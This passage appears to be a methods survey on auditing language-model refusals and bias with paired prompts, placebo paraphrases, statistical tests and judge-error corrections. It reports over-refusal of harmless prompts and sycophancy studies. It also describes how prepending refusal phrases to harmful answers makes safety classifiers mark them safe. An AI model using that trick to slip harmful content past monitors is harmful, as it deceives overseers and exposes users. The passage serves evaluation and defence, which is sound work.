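Suppose a model refuses a question with probability p. Two runs of that question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% if the model refuses half the time and 18% if it refuses 90% of the time. An auditor who runs each member of a pair once will count these disagreements as flips even if the cue has no effect.

The flip rate can also fail to reflect a large effect. Suppose the model refuses the plain question half the time and a cue raises this to 90%. A plain run and a run with the cue then disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50%, the same as two plain runs.

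Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of the requests got more than one label in five runs, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, the range was 13% to 24%. Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, partly because rounding differs when a computer processes requests in batches. Some of the label changes also came from the labeling model.

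Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. The flip rate will therefore be high for any cue if many of the base prompts are borderline requests.

These rates are higher than two runs would give, because five runs have more chances to disagree. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, the chance of at least one disagreement is 41% in five runs, compared with 18% in two. A baseline of repeated runs is fair only if it uses as many runs as the comparison with the cue.

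Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found much less noise than Larsen did. They sent 370 harmful requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero. DeepSeek-V3's wording nearly always varied between runs, but the verdict on whether a response was unsafe never changed for either model. Their judge ran at temperature zero and chose between two labels, while Larsen's had some randomness and chose among three. The two studies also tested different models. An auditor can't rely on another study's noise level and has to measure it with the same model, judge and settings as the audit.

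### Flips after an edit that should not matter

A placebo edit is a rewording that should leave the answer unchanged. It serves a similar purpose to a sugar pill in a drug trial, where some patients improve after taking any pill.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models on 370 requests and reworded each request in four ways: translating it into another language and back, translating it into Chinese, mixing Chinese phrases into the English, and turning it into an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests that had produced a safe response in the original wording produced an unsafe one in at least one other wording. Rewording also caused new refusals for 6% to 18% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had answered. Repetition alone produced no new unsafe responses in the two models they checked, so the new wording must have caused the unsafe responses in those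 models.

Yang and colleagues directly compared a cue with a placebo. They took diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and removed those where the patient's gender matters clinically, which left 919. In one version of each question, they swapped every gendered word. In the placebo version, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens. They tested two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

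| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| Llama-based, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The smaller model's diagnosis changed in one case out of seven after the patient's gender was swapped (first row), but comparison with the paraphrases gives no sign that gender matters more than any other small change of wording. Without that comparison, the changes could be mistaken for an effect of gender. The larger model changed its answers about half as often, but it did so 1.4 points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. The smaller model's result is better known because it appears in the paper's abstract, but it is not a finding about both models.

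### Matching the size of the edit

A placebo should change about as much text as the cue does. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five levels, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens, and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. The flip rate rose from 6% at the lowest level to 14% at the highest, and from 5% to 13% when the question was whether the patient should visit a clinic. A placebo that changes much more text than the cue would therefore make the cue's effect look too small, and one that changes much less would make it look too large.

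Their matching procedure works in steps:

1. Count how many tokens the cue changes, as a share of the original prompt.
2. Ask a model for a paraphrase that changes the same share.
3. Measure the result and ask again if it misses the target by more than half a percentage point, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt is close enough, keep the nearest one that does not exceed the target.

One description came from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezed. Swapping her gender changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

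The procedure works well for small cues. It hit the target for 97.5% of the edits that changed at most 5% of the tokens, but for only 22% of those that changed more than 20%. Making the language of the sneezing patient's message more colorful took 222 token changes, while the closest paraphrase made 142. Every paraphrase that missed the target made too few changes, which makes Yang and colleagues' negative results more convincing and their positive result for colorful language slightly less convincing.

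Many safety cues add text to a prompt instead of replacing it. Paraphrasing a question is a poor control for putting "I am a defense lawyer" in front of it, because only the lawyer statement makes the prompt longer. A better placebo is an irrelevant statement of the same length in the same position. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) describes a control of this kind for a much longer cue, an earlier exchange about auditing. To test whether that exchange affected a model's later judgments, the researchers replaced it with an equally long exchange about something else.

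No added sentence is entirely neutral. Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment," which might suggest a frail patient. For the defense-lawyer audit, it would be safer to use ten or twenty statements like "I am writing this at my kitchen table" and report how much their effects vary. If the lawyer phrase raises refusals more than any of these statements does, length and position are unlikely to explain the increase.

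### Three measures of change

The flip rate uses only the final verdict, so it misses any change in probability that does not alter the verdict. Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the probabilities themselves. If P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, and M(k) is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ_k P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ Σ_k Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)]

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions never share an answer. It is about 0.02 whether the chance of a refusal rises from 5% to 15% or falls from 15% to 5%, so the divergence doesn't show whether refusals became more or less likely.

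A signed regression measures direction. Let Δ_i be the log odds of a given answer after the cue minus the log odds after the placebo, for base prompt i. Let d_i be +1 if the cue changes the prompt one way, such as from male to female, and −1 if it changes the prompt the other way. The model is

Δ_i = β d_i + ε_i

where ε_i is whatever else affects prompt i. The estimate of β is the average of d_i × Δ_i, which is the typical movement in the cue's direction. If half the prompts change each way, anything that every edit does equally, such as making "yes" slightly more likely, cancels out.

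| Measure | Shows direction? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | No | One verdict per prompt |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | No | Token probabilities, or many runs per prompt |
| Signed regression | Yes | Token probabilities, or many runs per prompt |

Yang and colleagues simulated edits of known strength and found that the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time in conditions where the flip rate did hardly better than chance. The flip rate is weakest when nearly all answers are the same. Llama-3.1-8B recommended tests or a specialist for 99 of the 100 patients, so an edit could rarely change the recommendation.

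Token probabilities are most useful when the answer is a single word. A refusal in free text can begin in many ways, and some companies do not release the probabilities. The auditor then has to run each version many times and estimate the refusal probability from the results. Estimated divergences are never negative, so chance makes them too large. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, two sets of ten runs of that same prompt have an average divergence of about 0.04, twice the value for a real change in refusal rate from 5% to 15%.

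A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the divergence between the answers to two versions of a prompt. The auditor pools the answers to both versions, shuffles them into two new groups, recalculates the divergence and repeats this thousands of times. If few shuffles give a divergence as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend the idea to whole responses. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then test whether responses to the edited prompt resemble the original responses as closely as the original responses resemble one another.

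Rauba and colleagues' method works on any model that returns text, but it may miss many relevant changes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have mattered, across eight models, most of them small or old. Those low figures could also mean that the models ignored relevant changes. A positive result shows only that the edit had an effect, so the auditor still has to run the same test on a harmless rewording.

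### What happened to published findings

The 2025 MedPerturb study concluded that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated its first experiment on two Llama 3.1 models, adding matched paraphrases for comparison. They swapped or removed the gender in 100 patient descriptions, or made the language more uncertain or more colorful, and asked three yes-or-no questions about care. Using five measures of change, they ran 120 tests across the two models. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colorful language on the smaller model.

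The 120 tests are not independent, because the five measures use the same prompts. The five significant results came from two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, with ten answers to each version. By this standard, 14 of the 24 combinations showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. An auditor who controlled only for randomness would have reported effects of uncertain language on every question in both models, and effects of gender on two questions in the larger model.

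The drop from 14 to two is not entirely due to the paraphrases. The comparison with repeated runs used ten sampled answers and tested for any difference. The comparison with paraphrases used other measures and required the cue to cause more change than the paraphrase did, which is harder to show. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to separate the causes.

A cue can also matter more than rewording, as the personas did on average in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' study. But phrasing had large effects on individual models that the average doesn't show. The researchers tried nine phrasings, combining three wordings of the question with three degrees of strictness about the answer's format. When the prompt left the format open, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of requests to judge offensiveness, compared with 23% over all formats. Llama 2 7B instead refused less often with the open format,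 at 61% compared with 77%. A demand to "only answer with the label" is arguably a different request, so these format changes would make poor placebos.

### Equal flip rates can hide a direction

Suppose an auditor tests 100 questions, and both a paraphrase and a cue flip 15 of them. By flip rate alone, the cue does no more than the paraphrase. The auditor then looks at which way each verdict changed:

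| Edit | Answer became refusal | Refusal became answer | Flip rate | Change in refusal rate | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 8 | 7 | 15% | +1 point | 1.0 |
| Cue | 14 | 1 | 15% | +13 points | 0.001 |

The p-values come from the exact version of McNemar's test, which ignores the 85 pairs that did not flip and calculates how likely the 15 flips were to split at least this unevenly by chance. If the edit is equally likely to cause a flip in either direction, each flip is like a fair coin toss. There are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, equally likely sequences of 15 tosses, and 16 of them contain at least 14 heads. Doubling 16/32,768 to include equally uneven splits the other way gives 0.00098. The formula that Gao and colleagues used is an approximation that works well for hundreds of flips, but the exact version is better for a few dozen or fewer.

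The same distinction applies to Haq and Saldías's results. Their count of 706 prompts with mixed outcomes shows how many prompts flipped, but not in which direction. Their regression, which allows each prompt its own tendency to be refused, estimates that stating a Black instead of a White identity raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points.

Even when a cue shifts responses mostly in one direction, this doesn't prove that the cue's meaning is responsible, because harmless rewording can do the same. When Zhou and colleagues translated requests into Chinese, 24 of GPT-4o-mini's responses became unsafe and only two became safe. Six of their 20 combinations of model and rewording showed a significant shift in one direction, mostly toward safer responses.

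Yang and colleagues found something similar when they repeated a 2021 study that tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, for bias in pain treatment. Of 28 comparisons between groups of patients, five showed a significant difference in how likely the model was to deny treatment. In four of those five, the matched paraphrase also changed that likelihood significantly. This casts doubt on the racial explanation but doesn't refute it, since two significant effects can differ greatly in size.

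The best test compares the cue with the placebo directly. In the example with 100 questions, the auditor would run McNemar's test on the cue versions and the paraphrased versions, leaving out the originals. Yang and colleagues did this kind of direct comparison for GPT-2 using the signed regression. Describing a man as Asian instead of White significantly lowered the log odds of treatment relative to the fixed-sentence placebo, but not relative to the matched paraphrase.

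#### A direction that flips barely register

Yang and colleagues' clearest positive result comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked for each person's profession. Then they swapped the gendered words.

In the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The signed regression, however, gave a β of about −0.5, so making a biography female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about half a unit. A shift of that size would cut a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. It rarely changed an answer, though, because the model assigned very high probabilities to most of its answers.

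The smaller model showed a shift of the same size. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the model's excess flips were no longer significant, but the regression result was still highly significant. An auditor who could see only the verdicts might have missed the bias.

#### The DiscrimEval result

In 2023, Anthropic researchers published DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, along with evidence of demographic bias in Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios to compare a 60-year-old white man with 14 other profiles on the two Llama models. The average shifts were large. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log odds of "yes" by 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 profiles produced a significantly larger change than a matched paraphrase did.

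This is weaker evidence against bias than it seems, because all of these tests measured the size of the change but not its direction. For example, paraphrasing could raise the log odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other half, while describing the person as Black could raise them by 1 in every scenario. Both would change the log odds by the same amount in each scenario, but the average effect would be 0 for paraphrasing and 1 for race.

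Yang and colleagues left out the signed regression here because each profile is compared with one reference, not swapped in both directions. They could have used a simpler signed test by subtracting the paraphrase's shift from the profile's shift in each scenario, then testing whether the average difference was zero. They publish the average signed shift for every profile but not for the paraphrases, so it is still unclear whether these two models are biased.

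### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

If a paraphrase changes what the user is asking, some of the flips it causes are legitimate. Counting them makes the baseline too high, which can hide a real effect of the cue. Yang and colleagues point out that no rewording of a medical description is certain to preserve its meaning, because a small change of emphasis can suggest a different diagnosis.

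According to Zhou and colleagues' judge, translating requests or mixing languages preserved the intent of 92% to 94% of them, but rephrasing them as indirect questions preserved the intent of only 82%. Some of the indirect questions had become abstract, which helps explain why this rephrasing led to fewer unsafe responses in several models.

Automatic checks of placebo edits are not very reliable either. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two models judged whether such edits were acceptable. One accepted 88% to 97% of them, depending on the data, and the other only 44% to 72%. Their agreement ranged from barely better than chance to moderate. The stricter model's stated reason for rejecting an edit was often that swapping a synonym had made the text less fluent or changed its subject.

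*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, for a study of which subject a model protects first, such as a dog or a watercolor when both are out in the rain. Two judges checked every paraphrase for meaning, constraints, natural English and a real change of wording, and the researchers dropped any that either judge rejected on any point. They also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. None of the four models tested showed a reliable shift in behavior on the 262 remaining prompts.

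The researchers chose which paraphrases to keep without looking at the tested models' answers. If an auditor discards paraphrases that cause flips, assuming they must have changed the meaning, the baseline will be close to zero and almost any cue will seem to have an effect.

Paraphrases that pass strict screening tend to be the most conservative, so they may change less text than the cue does. An auditor should therefore measure the share of changed tokens again after screening.

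### What a null result can rule out

A cue that does not significantly exceed its placebo may have no effect, or the audit may have been too small to detect one. Even with 919 questions, the MedQA comparison does not rule out an effect in the smaller model. That model's answers flipped 0.8 points more often with the cue than with the paraphrase, and the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about 2 points fewer flips with the cue to 3 points more. That range includes the 1.4-point excess that Yang and colleagues detected in the larger model, so the two results do not conflict.

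The MedPerturb comparisons are much less precise because they use only 100 patient descriptions. On the question about visiting a clinic, colorful language flipped the smaller model's answers 6 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. This difference was not statistically significant, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence on the same prompts was. A 6-point difference would be a large effect for a service that handles millions of requests.

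Zhou and colleagues estimate that, with the 26 flips in a typical comparison, McNemar's test would reliably detect a direction only if at least 78% of the flips went the same way. Auditors should therefore report the range of effects that the data allow. "The cue raised refusals by between −1 and 4 points more than the placebo" is more informative than "no significant difference" because it lets readers decide whether 4 points would matter.

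### Rewording alignment evaluations

Most of this evidence concerns refusals and medical decisions. In 2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training program, spent five days studying how rewording affects tests of honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, ranging from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing. The participants tested 14 models, running each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

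They expected that more capable models would be steadier and that deeper changes of wording would have larger effects. The results were too noisy to support either idea, and effects in one model or test seldom carried over to another. Many scores were also close to the top or bottom of the scale, so they had little room to move in one direction.

The participants then compared the size of the changes, regardless of direction, with the variation between runs of the original prompt. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost all the models' scores more than rerunning the original prompt did. The pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion. These results support the modest conclusion that wording can affect a measured alignment property by more than chance, but they do not show which kinds of wording matter.

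Hypothetical framing increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, and this was the only consistent pattern. It involved one combination of variation and test, out of 26 variations and three tests, and the link with capability depended largely on a few weak Llama models. Making a question hypothetical may also change the request, which would make the framing a cue rather than a harmless rewording.

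The main weakness was that the project had too few base prompts, with two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. Repeating a prompt reduces the noise in that prompt's result but provides no information about other prompts. The project used about 870 runs per model, which would have been enough to test more than 100 base prompts with one paraphrase each, at four runs per version.

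## Scoring the answers

In a résumé audit, the outcome is easy to record because an employer either calls the applicant back or doesn't. In a prompt audit, a judge has to classify each answer. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. The judge's mistakes and classification rule can both change the measured gap between arms.

### What counts as a refusal

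Many answers fall somewhere between full help and outright refusal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 protein-design requests to 19 models, five times each, and sorted the answers into five levels:

| Level | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 52.8% |
| Partial help, with something important left out | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a narrower question | 1.1% |
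| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| No usable response, for reasons other than safety | 1.3% |

Direct and indirect refusals together make up 30.2% of the answers. Adding the unusable responses gives 31.5%, and adding partial help gives 47.3%. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task but named increasingly dangerous proteins. Counting the softer categories as refusals raises the rate by 18.0 points for the harmless proteins and 13.5 points for the most dangerous ones, which narrows the gap between them by 4.5 points.

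The scoring rule can matter much more than that. Suppose a model gives these answers to 100 harmless questions, with and without "I am a defense lawyer" (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Plain | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 70 | 50 |
| Partial help | 10 | 25 |
| Clarifying question | 5 | 10 |
| Safe but useless reply | 5 | 5 |
| Outright refusal | 10 | 10 |

If only outright refusals count, the refusal rates are the same. If clarifying questions and useless replies count too, the rate for the lawyer is 5 percentage points higher, and if anything short of a full answer counts, it is 20 points higher.

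The best rule for scoring partial help depends on whether the request is harmful. If it is, partial help may still be dangerous and should count as compliance. An audit of over-refusal should also record partial help with harmless requests, since the user gets less than they asked for. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but help on the most sensitive requests, which a simple refusal rate does not show.

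Clarifying questions are harder to classify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has its judge label a reply such as "please provide the text" ambiguous if the request was harmless but incomplete. The reply stays in the total but counts as neither a refusal nor an answer. Under that rule, the 8.3-point gap between Black and White users in Haq and Saldías's dialect study would disappear, because the gap consists of requests for clarification. If the request was already complete, a question like "Why do you want to know?" is closer to a refusal. An auditor can test this by answering the question and checking whether the model then helps.

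### When the score depends on the user

Refusals are sometimes too rare to be a useful measure. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) sent three open models 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum, with and without short bios that varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI). The models refused only 0.04% of the time. Claude therefore graded each answer as low, medium or high risk in seven categories, worth 2, 1 or 0 points each. The safety score was the percentage of the 14 possible points that the answer earned. Claude generally rated vague or evasive answers as medium risk, so they lost points without counting as high risk.

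Scores were about 15 points higher for users with a low BMI than for those with a high BMI in two models, and 25 points higher in the third. Scores were also higher for women than for men, and for White users than for Black or Asian users, mostly by less than five points.

However, Claude saw the bios when it graded the answers, and the grading rules depended on them. One category rates an answer high risk if it fails to recognize disordered eating in a user who doesn't fit the stereotype of a thin, young, white woman. Identical advice could lose points when the user is a man. A change from low to high risk in one category lowers the score by 2/14, or about 14 points, so this rule alone could produce the gender and race gaps, but not the 25-point BMI gap. Another rule grades general diet advice more strictly when the user shows signs of an eating disorder. This works in the opposite direction,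 against the low-BMI bios, which described severely underweight people who wanted to lose more weight.

Grading advice by its likely effect on the person who receives it makes clinical sense, but the gap in scores then combines a difference in the answers with a difference in the grading standard. To separate them, an auditor could regrade some answers with the bios exchanged. Any change in score would come from the grading, since the answers would be the same.

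A clinician checked 90 answers that Claude had graded and gave the same grade 74% of the time. All 90 were answers to questions without a bio, so the check doesn't show whether Claude graded answers to men and women equally well. The two agreed least in the category about stereotypes, where the user's identity matters most.

### The arithmetic of judging errors

A judge can miss a refusal, or it can mistake another kind of answer for one. Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals the judge catches, and c the share of other answers it correctly clears. In the notation of this section, the formula in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, is

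apparent refusal rate = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

The first part is the refusals the judge catches, and the second is the other answers it mislabels. The table applies the formula to two audits:

| Audit and arm | True rate | Refusals caught | Other answers cleared | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, cue | 30% | 90% | 95% | 30.5% |
| Equal accuracy, plain | 20% | 90% | 95% | 22% |
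| Unequal accuracy, cue | 20% | 90% | 90% | 26% |
| Unequal accuracy, plain | 20% | 90% | 95% | 22% |

When the judge is equally accurate in both arms, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1. Here that factor is 0.85, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. Such errors can hide a small effect, but on average they don't create one. In the second audit, the judge clears fewer of the answers in the cue arm, which creates an apparent gap of 4 points where none exists. Testing more prompts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

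When refusals are uncommon, mislabeling ordinary answers is a greater danger than mislabeling refusals. With a true refusal rate of 20%, a 5-point difference in c between arms creates a 4-point gap, while the same difference in s creates only a 1-point gap.

Fiedler gives an example in which judges' unequal accuracy reversed a result. Two judge models marked biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 as right or wrong. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two arms of an audit instead of two models.

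### Judges that see the cue

A judge that reads the whole prompt also reads the cue, which may affect its verdict. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model, which scores answers to train another model. They gave it identical answers to prompts that differed only in race or gender. It scored the answer higher with the white version of the prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, and with the male version in 73.8%. A refusal judge may not have a bias this large, because a reward model rates overall quality instead of detecting refusals.

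The cue's effect on a judge probably depends on what the cue conveys. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped labels describing who had written them. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed one model's rate of choosing the first answer by 74 percentage points. Gender and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects. All the labels described the writer of the answer, not the user, and the judges were older models such as GPT-4o. Still, the results suggest that a claim to be a lawyer may bias a judge more than a name does.

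The judges mentioned the labels in only about 10% of their explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories, averaged over all the labels. An auditor therefore can't rule out this bias by reading a judge's explanations of its choices.

### Refusal phrases in harmful answers

Hiding the cue does not solve the problem if the cue changes the style of the answers. For example, a model might apologize more often to one group of users before giving the same harmful help.

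In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied how refusal phrases affect safety classifiers, models trained to detect harmful content. They added a refusal phrase to harmful answers and left the harmful content unchanged. At least one of three such phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to safe for 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for three neutral sentences. The effect varied widely among the nine classifiers they tested. For two trained on more varied examples of safe answers, refusal phrases changed about as many verdicts as neutral sentences did, roughly 5% or less.

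The training data probably explain much of this. In WildGuard's data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful", so a classifier could learn that refusal language means an answer is safe. Feng and colleagues found a similar imbalance in another training set, and classifiers trained on it were also vulnerable.

This can create a false gap in harmful compliance between the two arms. Suppose a model gives harmful help 40% of the time in both arms, but half of the harmful answers in the cue arm also contain a refusal phrase. If the classifier misses 38% of the harmful answers with a refusal phrase and makes no other errors, the measured rate in the cue arm is about 32%. The cue seems to make the model safer, although users receive just as much harmful help.

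A good score on an ordinary test does not rule this out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that WildGuard agreed with human labelers 96.3% of the time on whether answers to XSTest prompts were refusals, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Yet in Feng and colleagues' tests, at least one of the three phrases made WildGuard relabel 51.5% of harmful answers as refusals. A validation set needs enough answers that contain both a refusal and harmful help.

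### Flips that were only rephrased refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows how much scoring errors can matter when real flips are rare. The study concerns the rounding differences that arise when a computer processes requests in batches.

Kadadekar tested whether batching changes refusals, using pairs of identical prompts that differed only in batch conditions. Besides safety prompts, the study included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to check whether batching affected safety more than other behavior. In a first test of three small models, the verdicts from automatic scoring changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the ordinary questions.

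A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, including some where the model had refused both times but in different words. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, less than a third of the original figure and close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions. A larger test of 15 models also found that safety verdicts did not generally change more often than others.

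A small scoring error rate was enough to cause this. The scorer produced a false flip in only about one pair in 300 (the difference between 0.51% and 0.16%), but real flips were even rarer.

In a later experiment, Kadadekar reran 55 candidates. With standard software, the text changed in 25 cases and the verdict in 22. With software that calculates the same way for any batch size, neither changed. This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes in text. It doesn't show that all 22 changed verdicts were correct, because false changes caused by rephrasing would also have disappeared once the text stayed the same.

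The corrected rate depends on one reviewer's judgment, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. The reviewer checked only apparent flips, so the review could lower the rate but not raise it. It would have missed any pair in which the scorer gave the same verdict to a refusal and a harmful answer.

### Checking the judge

The simplest precaution is to hide the cue by showing the judge the base prompt in both arms and deleting phrases such as "as a defense lawyer, you will know" from the answers. When scoring depends on who the user is, Demir and colleagues' method is a good alternative. They score both arms' answers under the same version of the prompt, changing words for gender or race in the answers to match, so that any preference for that version affects both arms.

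The auditor should also compare the judge with people separately in each arm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for recovering the true rate from the apparent one:

true rate = (apparent rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the cue arm of the unequal-accuracy example, this gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 20%. Each arm needs its own values of s and c. When Fiedler applied one set of values to both models in the biology example, the correction increased the error, putting Gemma 3 as much as 33 points behind.

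Estimating these values takes a lot of human labeling. If people label 100 non-refusals in each arm to estimate c, and everything else is known exactly, the corrected gap in the example still has a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take more than 1,000 labels per arm.

Reviewing the flips often takes less work, because pairs with the same verdict in both arms contribute nothing to the gap. Two people who don't know which arm an answer came from should read every flip, along with a random sample of the other pairs to look for flips the judge missed. Suppose an audit of 1,000 pairs has 60 apparent flips, and reviewers find no missed flips in a sample of 100 from the other 940 pairs. The judge could still have missed flips in up to 3% of those 940 pairs, or about 28, so the sample may need to be larger.

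Using several judge models helps, but it doesn't replace human review. Weidener and colleagues took the majority verdict of three models and, when all three disagreed, chose the most restrictive label. They say these disagreements did not affect the refusal rate, because almost all the disputed answers ended up in the three lowest levels of their five-level scale. But any three different labels on that scale must include one of those levels, so the tie-breaking rule made this outcome almost inevitable. The rule decided only 2% of answers, but the auditor should check how many verdicts depend on such a rule.

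A judge model may also decline to judge harmful material. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports these cases separately, since a small rewording can change whether a judge gives a verdict. Dropping these cases could distort a comparison if the judge declines more often in one arm. An auditor can send them to human reviewers, or calculate the gap twice, counting every missing verdict first as a refusal and then as an answer.

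The auditor should choose a main scoring rule before seeing the results and also report the gap under other reasonable rules. In the invented defense-lawyer example, the auditor would publish all three gaps (0, 5 and 20 points) and the number of answers of each type, so that readers who would classify partial help differently can recalculate the result.

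## From group averages to single prompts

Once a judge has classified the answers, the auditor has an average gap between the arms and a list of flips. Neither shows which prompts the cue affects. The gap could come from all the prompts or from a few of them, and any single flip could be due to chance.

Researchers who study hiring have the same problem with employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan showed that employers in Boston and Chicago favored White-sounding names on average, but that average doesn't help a regulator decide which employers to investigate. Individual replies don't help much either. An employer who calls Emily and not Lakisha may be discriminating, or may have had time to call only one of two equal applicants. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names overall, yet nearly a third of its flips (443 of 1,396) favored the Black name.

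### What four applications reveal about one employer

Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, treat a résumé audit as thousands of small experiments, one per job. For each job, the employer calls back White applicants with probability p_w and Black applicants with probability p_b, and discriminates if the two differ. Four applications are far too few to estimate these probabilities for one job. But the results from all the jobs together show how common discrimination is, which affects how strongly any one job's results suggest it.

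Suppose employers don't discriminate and each job receives two White and two Black applications. Among jobs where exactly two applicants are called back, both should be White in one in six by chance, both Black in one in six, and one of each in the rest. If both are White in far more than one in six, employers must be discriminating when filling some of these jobs, and the size of the excess sets a lower limit on how many.

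Kline and Walters applied this reasoning to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and to Nunley and colleagues' 2015 study of jobs for recent college graduates. The average racial gap was about 3 percentage points in each study.

| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Nunley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,112 | 2,305 |
| Standard deviation of the gap across jobs | 8.2 points | 10.2 points |
| Jobs that discriminate against Black applicants | at least 13% | at least 17% |
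| The same, among jobs that called both White applicants and neither Black one | at least 72% | at least 85% |

Discrimination was slight at most jobs and heavy at a few. The 85% in the last row is uncertain, because Kline and Walters estimated the same share at 62% when they fitted a simpler model to the same data. In that model, an employer either treats the groups alike or penalizes Black applicants by a fixed amount. How strongly one employer's replies indicate discrimination therefore depends on assumptions about all the other employers.

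A conventional significance test does badly here. With four applications per job, a rule that wrongly flagged only 1% of the jobs where the employer doesn't discriminate would still flag more of those than discriminating jobs, because discriminating jobs are a minority and four replies are seldom enough to detect one. Kline and Walters suggest flagging a job only if it is at least 80% likely to be discriminating. In their simulations with ten applications per job, this rule caught only about 7.5% of the discriminating jobs, but it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of the others. Roughly nine in ten flagged jobs would be discriminating.

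The method assumes that an employer's reply to one application does not depend on the others. Kline and Walters found no sign of such dependence in studies with four or eight applications per job, but they expect the assumption to fail if someone sends hundreds to one employer. This expected failure limits how much a hiring researcher can learn about any single job.

### Finding the companies that discriminate

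A large company posts many jobs, so a researcher can test it repeatedly without overwhelming any one manager. Kline and colleagues chose 108 large companies, picked up to 125 jobs at each, all in different counties, and sent up to eight applications per job.

The companies' measured gaps varied partly because of chance. To find out how much the true gaps varied, Kline and colleagues subtracted the variation that chance would produce:

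variance of true gaps = variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error

The true racial gaps averaged 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

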